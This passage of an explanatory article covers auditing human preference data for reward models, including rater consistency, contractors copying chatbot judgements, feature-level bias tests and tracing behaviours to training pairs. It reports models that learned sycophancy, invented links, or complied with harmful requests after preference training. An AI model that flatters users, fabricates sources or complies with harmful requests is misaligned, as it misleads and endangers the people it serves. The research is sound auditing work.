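If a rater gives the same answer two very different scores, at least one of them doesn't reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests based on this idea. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or check whether the rater takes similar positions on related items.

They tried the first test on PRISM and found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They sorted these cases into four categories.

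| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference ("non-attitude") | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Slip or misunderstanding | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

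Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude the first kind of response or give it less weight, ask better questions to reduce the second, fix the task or screen raters to deal with the third, and train on the fourth.

The researchers chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the counts don't show how common each category is among all ratings. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to prefer one greeting to another. A rater who scored the reply to "Hello" against other replies on the screen might have had a reason the researchers missed.

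The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and rated a reworded version 0. The 16.7% figure comes from only three pairs of equivalent prompts.

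Consistency tests can't find a stable bias. A rater who always prefers flattery will pass, as will one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". The researchers acknowledge the second problem and suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria.

### Noise or a minority's view?

A different measure of consistency produced the finding that removing inconsistent raters can reverse the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped its prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. They counted ratings with a low ratio as consistent.

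Raters who judge by theme do better on this measure. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about privacy a 90 and every prompt about money a 10. The ratings don't vary within a theme, so the ratio is 0. Another rater gives serious requests a 90 and mild ones a 10 on both themes. These ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so the ratio is about 1. The researchers interpret that as weak or absent preferences, but this rater may have read the prompts more carefully than the first.

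The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, though the paper's summary describes the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering.

The 18.6% figure may also be too high. In simulations that sampled five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The published figure seems to add these two counts together. The first count alone would be about 11%, which is still a large effect for a quality check.

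If the filter removed only random errors that cancel out, the average should hardly have moved. The shift could mean that the filter removed people who sincerely think fewer things are harmful. But careless ratings can also look lenient. Suppose careful raters average 75 out of 100, and another rater reads carefully half the time and otherwise picks random numbers that average 50. That rater's average is 62.5, or 12.5 points lower, even though their opinions are no more lenient.

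Age, politics, education and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wasn't removing one demographic group. The raters it removed could still share an opinion, since people who disagree about harm may not differ in any trait the survey recorded.

Repeated questions could separate the two explanations. A lenient rater would give a prompt a low score both times, while a careless one would often give two different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate this would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. Discarding half the raters seems unwise until a developer has run a check like this. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves the reward model.

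### Judgements pasted from a chatbot

Some raters use a chatbot to make their judgments. Cox interviewed three contractors who work on OpenAI's models and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens all the time. Another contractor admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

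Other contractors are responsible for catching raters who use AI. A document for these reviewers bans AI detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable, and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished very quickly. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions, because that could help raters hide their use of AI.

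Most of these signs appear only when a rater writes something. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then picks that answer leaves no wording to examine, and can wait a few minutes before clicking so that the timing looks normal.

The statistical checks may even favour raters who copy a model. In *TaP*, language models agreed with human raters close to 80% of the time, and sometimes more, so someone copying a model would look about as reliable as an honest colleague. Several people copying the same model would agree with each other almost perfectly. The Dawid–Skene method would probably rate them as the most accurate, for the same reason that it favoured Gus and Hana.

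Raters who copy an AI model's choices may make the feedback more sycophantic, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. If 30% of raters copied a model that chose the sycophantic version 80% of the time, and the rest chose it half the time, the sycophantic version would win about 59% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, that is enough to raise sycophantic answers from 10% of a model's output to about 81%. One OpenAI project that Cox describes asks contractors to make sure that ChatGPT isn't too sycophantic, so raters who copied a chatbot there could undermine the check they were hired to make.

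### Checking who got which tasks

Even if every judgement is honest and careful, the way tasks are assigned can hide or create bias. *PLLuM* gave all prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics to annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had received extra training. This is a sensible way to handle difficult material, but if those annotators lean one way on abortion, the records contain no one else's judgements to compare with theirs. Sending a random sample of the same prompts to other raters would provide a comparison.

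To detect deliberate steering, an auditor would have to examine which items were assigned to which raters. One approach is to use each rater's past judgements to predict how they would rate the items they received, then add up the predictions. The auditor then shuffles the assignments at random a thousand times, keeping everyone's workload the same, and calculates the total each time. If only five of the shuffled totals are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as a policy of sending medical questions to doctors.

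### What an outside auditor would need

Each check needs records that developers rarely publish. The table combines what Ghafouri et al. and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report about the preference data available to outsiders.

| Check | Records needed | Usually available? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and Dawid–Skene | Separate verdicts on the same items, with a code for each rater | Rater codes only sometimes |
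| Consistency | Repeated or reworded items, with dates | Rarely |
| Effects of strain | Times, workload, breaks and earlier content for each rater | Times often, the rest rarely |
| Steering by assignment | A log of who received which task | Often missing |

An auditor would also need the hidden test questions, the rules in force on each date, and the judgements that the developer discarded. Without the discarded judgements, the auditor couldn't tell whether nobody had dissented or someone had removed every dissenter from the dataset.

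Companies may be publishing less about their raters than they used to. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic described the education, age and sex of its raters in 2022, but for Claude 3 and Claude 4 it made only general statements about working with data platforms. Outsiders also can't tell how many people who label disturbing content later compare chatbot answers, so they can't test whether the strain of labeling carries over into the comparisons.

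Developers have some good reasons for keeping these records private. A detailed history could identify a rater even without a name, and it would help anyone who wanted to steer assignments. A developer could let an auditor add repeated questions and questions with known answers to raters' regular work, and publish only the totals. This would test current raters without releasing anyone's history, but it couldn't show how earlier raters judged the pairs used to train existing models.

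## Can bias be found in the answers raters chose?

Even without rater codes or task logs, an auditor can compare the answers raters chose with the ones they rejected. If a feature appears more often in the chosen answers, a model trained on them will probably learn to produce it. This comparison can reveal a bias that nearly all raters share, which an auditor would usually miss by comparing raters with one another.

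### Counting one feature

Suppose an auditor suspects that raters like answers that open by praising the user's question, and has 10,000 preference pairs to check. In 9,600 of them, both answers do this or neither does, so those pairs can't show whether raters favor praise. In the other 400, exactly one answer praises the question. Raters chose the praising answer in 228 of these pairs and rejected it in 172.

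The preference rate, $p$, is 228/400, or 57%. With $n$ pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

The true rate therefore probably lies between 52% and 62%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. This range assumes that the 400 judgements are independent. It would be too narrow if a handful of people had made most of them, and the auditor can't check this without rater codes. With β at 0.1, a true preference of 57% would raise the share of a model's answers that contain praise from 10% to about 65%.

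Testing many features makes false alarms likely. An auditor who tests 40 features that raters don't care about should expect about two to appear significant at the 95% level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted 5% risk by the number of tests, which leaves 0.125% for each. If raters were indifferent to praise, a split at least as uneven as 228 to 172 would occur about 0.6% of the time. That split is significant if praise is the only feature tested, but not if it is one of 40. The same 57% share in 1,000 pairs would be significant in either case.

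Even when a result passes the test, a different feature of the answers may explain it. Suppose the praising answer is also the longer one in 340 of the 400 pairs and wins 204 of those (60%). In the other 60 pairs, it is shorter and wins 24 (40%). The longer answer then wins 60% of the time whether or not it contains the praise, so length could explain the whole result. But only those 60 pairs can separate the effect of praise from that of length, and their margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Analysts usually handle this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, but its estimates are also imprecise if the features rarely occur apart. Counterfactual pairs, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues made, would separate the features, but someone would have to judge the new pairs.

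### Testing a list of features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested 19 features at once on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had. Two were "target features" that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler features" that a model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment.

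The method needs scores from reward models as well as the pairs. The researchers used two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

Their first measure, feature imprint, is the number of points that a feature adds to an answer's reward. It comes from the regression

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} w_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

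Here $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, which consists of prompt $i$ and an answer. The term $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's imprint is $w_\tau$, the prompt's baseline is $\alpha_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain.

Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the reward model that hadn't trained on HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the one that had. The scale in the second model ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Training on the HH-RLHF raters' choices reduced the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, but someone who examined only the second model might have attributed its preference for eloquence to those raters.

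Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It was 43% before training on HH-RLHF and 26% afterwards. In 8% of pairs, the model agreed with the rater before training but not afterwards.

Some resistance is unavoidable, since even a faithful reward model will contradict some raters when people disagree. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of HH-RLHF's pairs, so many of them seem to be close calls. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the rater in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also did, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Revel and colleagues suspect that ambiguous pairs partly explain the resistance. The language models may also share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the raters'.

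The last measure, alignment robustness, shows whether a change of tone can make the reward model disagree with raters. The researchers had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and agreement fell from 74% to 71%. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

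The method depends on the list of features and on the model that applies it. Revel and colleagues found that language models disagreed about some of the labels. A feature missing from the list, such as a habit of recommending doctors, would not appear in the results.

### Sorting texts by human values

An auditor may care more about values than about style. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine academic journals for writing on human values and sorted what they found into seven groups. Five researchers first labelled the same 200 texts separately and agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They then assigned one group to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct.

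Of the hand-labelled texts, 37% were about seeking information for immediate use, 31% were about wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% were about justice and the rights of people and animals. Obi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the full range of preferences about justice from so few examples, which seems reasonable. Raters also made some bad choices, such as an answer that went along with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

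However, the method shows almost nothing about which way raters lean. The classifier put 33.84% of HH-RLHF's chosen texts under wisdom and knowledge, and 33.71% of the rejected ones. It put 1.76% of both under justice and rights. Both texts in a pair include the same prompt, which often determines the value the classifier assigns. A question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as seeking information whichever answer the rater chose. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text, so in longer conversations it may have missed the final answers, where the two texts differ.

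The small share for justice therefore mostly reflects what people asked. To learn what raters preferred, an auditor could look at pairs where one answer shows more concern for justice than the other and count how often raters chose that answer.

### Having a language model write the principles

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, starting with people's judgements and looking for a short constitution that would reproduce those judgements.

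A language model first reads individual pairs with the raters' choices and proposes principles that could explain them, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the next two steps group similar principles and keep one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, and votes for an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the researchers drop principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help predict the choices. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keep the best few.

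The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people had each judged. Language models already make most of the same choices as these people, so a model could predict the choices well while ignoring the constitution. To rule this out, the researchers reversed every choice. By default, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 new reversed pairs.

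To look for bias, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs of answers, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows, for each principle, how often raters chose the answer it favoured and the share of pairs it applied to.

| Principle favours an answer that | Chatbot Arena: chosen | Chatbot Arena: applies to | PRISM: chosen | PRISM: applies to |
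|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 97.1% | 57.7% | 96.9% |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 23.1% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 40.8% | 10.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% |

Chatbot Arena's voters disliked answers that put neutrality first, while PRISM's raters, who mostly discussed contentious subjects, liked them. The Arena figure comes from about 520 pairs, so its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. The first row probably makes raters look worse than they were, because the language model labeled an answer "overly lengthy" in 97% of pairs, which suggests that it was just picking the longer one.

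A constitution also leaves a lot open, such as which principle should win when one that favours short answers conflicts with one that favours examples. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same list of principles. In one, a language model read all the principles and chose an answer. In the other, each principle had one vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs of answers, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Different language models also agreed only 73% of the time about which answer a given principle favoured, compared with 81% when the same model applied it twice.

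Clifford, Findeis and colleagues raised agreement between the two methods to 78% by discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones. They also found that substantially different lists of principles could predict the choices equally well, so an auditor who finds one convincing constitution can't conclude that raters were following it.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, avoid the problem of conflicting principles by reporting each trait separately. For each pair, a language model marks which answer shows more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness. The toolkit comes with 40 traits and can also generate new ones. It summarises each trait's connection with raters' choices as

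$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the language model picks one answer for the trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement between those picks and the raters' choices. Because chance agreement is 50%, κ equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the preference rate. In the example about praise, κ is 0.14 and relevance is 0.04, so strength is 0.0056. If the same 57% preference applied to every pair, strength would be 0.14.

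This makes the measure good at finding broad habits and poor at finding narrow ones. If a company appears in only 500 of 100,000 pairs, the strength of a preference for that company can't exceed 0.005, even if raters favour it every time. An auditor looking for targeted manipulation should examine the preference rate on each subject separately.

On 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, confident statements 0.10 and conciseness −0.09. The results for MultiPref, another public dataset, are more informative because experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs of answers, so differences in their results must come from the judges. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both sets from non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Hiring experts would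 apparently weaken the preference for long answers without removing it.

### Finding features that nobody named

A language model that proposes principles may overlook a pattern it doesn't expect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first looked for consistent differences between answers and then asked a language model to describe them.

They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts a list of numbers into a second list, mostly zeros, and learns to reconstruct the original from it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that each non-zero number tends to represent one recognisable feature, whereas a single neuron in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things.

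The method first converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. The autoencoder learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model checks that description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions fail. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

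Raters' choices enter only in that final step. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, since raters can't express a preference about something on which the answers never differ. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differed more in substance, such as whether they mentioned the environment. A developer could run the earlier steps before paying anyone to judge the pairs.

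The largest effect in Chatbot Arena came from refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, the refusal was the right response to a toxic request, but voters chose the answer that complied. HH-RLHF's raters had the opposite preference, and an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. Combining the two datasets therefore trains a model on contradictory preferences.

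Movva and colleagues then reversed the choices in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a standard set of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. When trained with the reversed choices, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. The feature had evidently identified pairs that trained the reward model to favour unsafe answers.

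A more surprising effect in Community Alignment was that answers emphasising sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. Raters were probably objecting to advice that ignored the question. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. When another asked for help building a first website, the rejected answer recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including when someone asks about it.

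Some of Community Alignment's raters had explained their choices in writing, so Movva and colleagues could check their features directly against those explanations. In 5,000 pairs, at least one active feature matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. They also compared their method with an older one, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 from the new method significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 from the older one. The older method had also missed the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

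The features still leave out much of what raters respond to. On average, they captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right.

A more serious gap for detecting sycophancy is that the autoencoder is given the answers without the prompt. An answer that says muscle can turn into fat is the same input whether it contradicts the user or repeats the user's mistake. The method could therefore easily miss the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

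### When features travel together

All these methods measure correlations, so they can't establish why a rater chose an answer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* warns that raters may never have used the principles it finds, and that people could pick whichever explanation makes a group look bad. These problems matter most when data are scarce. In one of the paper's examples, the conclusion that people born in a particular region prefer concise answers is based on only 30 pairs.

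Developers still have a reason to act on a correlation, because a reward model can learn it whatever the rater was thinking. But the remedy depends on the cause. If raters chose correct answers that happened to be long, telling them to ignore length would do little good, since they weren't paying attention to it. Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is correct would help more.

The language model doing the analysis can also make traits look connected when they aren't. In *Feedback Forensics*, the answer that Gemini 2.5 Flash marked as more factually correct also tended to be the one it marked as more structured, verbose and confident. More accurate answers may really have these traits, or Gemini may be treating the traits as signs of accuracy. Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 comparisons themselves to check. When both they and Gemini marked a trait as relevant, Gemini's choice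 matched theirs 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. The finding that Arena's voters reward accuracy is therefore much less reliable than the finding that they reward length.

Changing the analysing model can change the result substantially. When the researchers compared GPT-5.1-Chat's answers with GPT-4o's, Gemini gave casual language a strength of 0.03, or almost no difference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 0.63 for the same answers. The two models were much closer on bold and italic text, at −0.50 and −0.64. *Feedback Forensics* recommends confirming such results with a second model from another developer. A second model wouldn't catch a bias that both models share, which could well happen if both learned from raters with similar tastes. For example, a model that has learned to treat confidence as a sign of quality may describe a preference for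 confident answers as a preference for helpful ones.

Features that seem unimportant alone can also matter in combination. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models extra information about HH-RLHF's answers, such as their length, their toxicity and whether they were refusals. Individual features had weak effects, but interactions between them influenced what the models learned. If raters liked long recipes but disliked long refusals, for example, a test of length across the whole dataset could show no preference. An auditor would have to check recipes and refusals separately to notice either preference.

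### A rule or a taste?

Suppose an auditor has ruled out chance, answer length and the quirks of the analysing model, and raters still choose praise 57% of the time. They may like praise, or they may be following a rule in their manual to reward it. If 14% of raters followed such a rule and the rest had no preference, praise would win 57% of comparisons.

A very high preference rate is a better but still unreliable sign that raters were following a rule. Under the Chinese standard, an answer free of the listed risks should almost always beat one that contains them. But even without instructions, nearly everyone would choose a readable answer over a garbled one.

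Pooled choices also don't show how many raters are responsible for a preference. The Community Alignment dataset includes rater codes, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how preferences varied between raters. Overall, raters strongly favoured lists over paragraphs, but about 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Without the codes, an auditor couldn't tell whether raters shared a mild preference or a minority with a strong one outweighed everyone else.

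The setting sometimes shows whether a preference came from the raters or from their instructions. Chatbot Arena's voters had no manual, so their dislike of refusals must be their own. In a company's private dataset, the same dislike could come from raters over-applying a rule against refusing harmless requests.

To tell whether a bias came from the rules or from the raters' own taste, an auditor would need to know what the rules were and when they changed. If the preference for praise jumped from 50% to 57% in the week after a new manual arrived, the manual would probably be the cause. If it stayed at 57% through several versions that never mentioned praise, the raters' own taste would be more likely. Developers could publish the date of each judgement and the version of the rules in force at the time, which would make this check possible without identifying any rater.

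## Can trained behaviour be traced back to particular judgements?

An auditor can also test a trained model for bias and trace any bias back to the preference pairs responsible. This shows what the model learned, which may include something nobody thought to look for when counting features in the dataset to see what a model could learn from it.

### Testing a reward model with matched answers

A reward model is easier to test than a chatbot because it scores every answer, whereas a chatbot may refuse to respond. An auditor can write pairs of answers that differ in only one respect and compare their scores. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) did this with left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same issues. Nearly all the reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher overall, including some trained on data meant to teach truthfulness.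 The bias varied by topic, favouring the left on climate, energy and labour unions but the right on taxes.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts from a standard test into this dialect, along with a better and a worse answer to each. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When the researchers compared each answer with its translation, every model scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models scored mainstream answers higher even when the question was in African American Language.

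Clumsy translation may explain some of that penalty. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two had no clear preference. But these were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so this test isn't decisive either.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the gaps were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on planning problems.

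Differences in reward scores between two prompts may also have no effect on training. The Bradley-Terry formula only compares answers to the same prompt, so raising the score of every answer to one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the comparisons. A bias matters more if the reward model ranks the same answers differently depending on who the prompt is about.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a Skywork reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The difference was larger for answers originally written for those prompts. Standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. One of their remedies is to take the answers to both versions of a prompt, swap words such as "she" and "he" where necessary,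 and score them all under the same version. Training then penalises any difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers.

These tests can't show where a bias came from. Mire and colleagues note that preference datasets contain little African American Language, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. The bias could also come from pretraining, as the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" did. To trace a bias to particular judgements, an auditor has to connect those judgements to the scores.

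### Estimating the effect of one judgement

The most direct method is to remove one preference pair, retrain the reward model and see what changes. Doing this for each of 15,000 pairs would take 15,000 training runs. An influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimates all the results from a single run. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to reward models. The influence of preference pair $d_i$ is

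$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i;\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The error on one pair, $\ell(d_i;\theta)$, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. $L$ is the total error on a validation set, a small collection of pairs whose judgements the auditor trusts. The symbol $\nabla$ lists how fast an error rises as each parameter increases, and $\top$ means that the formula multiplies two such lists to get a single number. $H$ measures how strongly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place, and its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the pull of one pair into a shift in the parameters.

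The influence $I$ of a judgement is how fast the error on the trusted pairs would rise if that judgement counted for slightly more. A positive influence means the judgement makes the reward model worse by the auditor's standard. Removing the judgement from a training set of $n$ pairs changes the error on the trusted pairs by about $-I/n$.

Suppose a reward model has only one parameter, a bonus for the longer answer, and raters chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. Training sets the bonus at ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The auditor trusts one pair, in which the shorter answer is better. The error's rate of change with respect to the bonus is −0.4 for a training pair that the longer answer won and 0.6 for the trusted pair, and $H$ is 0.24. The influence is therefore −0.6 × (−0.4) / 0.24, or 1, so removing the training pair should reduce the trusted error by about 0.01. Refitting the model to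 the other 99 pairs does reduce it, from 0.916 to 0.906.

All 60 pairs in which the longer answer won have the same influence, including any in which the longer answer was better. A real reward model has far more parameters and can distinguish some of these cases, but the method still flags judgements because they conflict with the trusted ones, whatever the reason for the conflict.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the choices to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. A reversed pair had a higher influence than an ordinary one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for other statistical methods. At the same rate of false alarms, the method also caught more reversed pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

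That would still produce many false alarms, because the reversed pairs were rare. A detector with the 71% result might catch half of the roughly 625 sycophantic reversals while flagging a fifth of the other 14,375 pairs. Only about one in ten flagged pairs would be reversed.

The researchers also applied the method to the original choices, using trusted pairs in which a concise answer had won. People rechecked the 100 judgements that seemed most harmful and 100 picked at random.

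| | Most harmful 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice was wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Original choice was right | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The flagged judgements were clearly worth a second look, but a developer who deleted all of them would also lose many good ones.

As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, which makes the method practical for a developer with a few experts. However, the pairs have to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the success rate fell to 62%. Like test questions with known answers, trusted pairs reveal only the biases that the auditor has thought of, and they carry over the experts' own biases.

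### From a behaviour to the pairs that taught it

Some newer methods trace behaviour using a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used activations to trace a problem that arose during the training of OLMo 2, an open language model. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference training with DPO, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

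To find the cause, the researchers took 150 prompts that the two versions of the model answered differently. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the earlier version's answer from those for the later version's, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represented the change in behaviour. They then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one in every preference pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction.

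In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers edited the dataset in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Reverse the choices in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

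Removing the top-ranked pairs didn't hurt the model's results on general tests, but reversing them slightly lowered its mathematics score. When many pairs were removed, the ranking worked better than a language model's judgements of toxicity or a gradient-based method related to influence functions. Both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Running the ranking on the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

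Language models generated this dataset, so the experiment traced a behaviour to preference pairs and not to human raters. If a dataset contained human judgements labelled with rater codes, an auditor could rank the pairs in the same way and check whether a few people had judged most of the top ones.

An auditor may also be able to predict a problem before training. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers ran preference pairs through a model and examined which concepts its activations represented in the chosen and rejected answers. From this they predicted which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken, and their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned ($R^2 = 0.9$).

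Most of their tests used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They expected training on it to make models more sycophantic, but an overall test found almost no change. Sycophancy increased only in a narrow setting, where the trained model praised users for nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. Another group of pairs rewarded answers with many links on sensitive subjects, and the model learned to produce links, almost all of them invented. The researchers reduced both problems but could not remove them.

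They had more success with a behaviour they had planted. After they added goblins to some of the training answers, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts. They used the method to find the cause, and changes to the data or training removed the effect. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so independent tests would be useful. Ai2, which develops OLMo, notes that the model's increased compliance could be traced because Ai2 publishes the individual chosen and rejected answers.

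Other researchers are trying to make tracing require less computation and depend less on particular test examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to a general concept, instead of to one example of bad behaviour. It found that simple tests of a model's activations can approximate these estimates and are about 20 times faster.

### When removing the examples changes little

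Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success. They studied supervised fine-tuning of a small version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to find the examples most responsible, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

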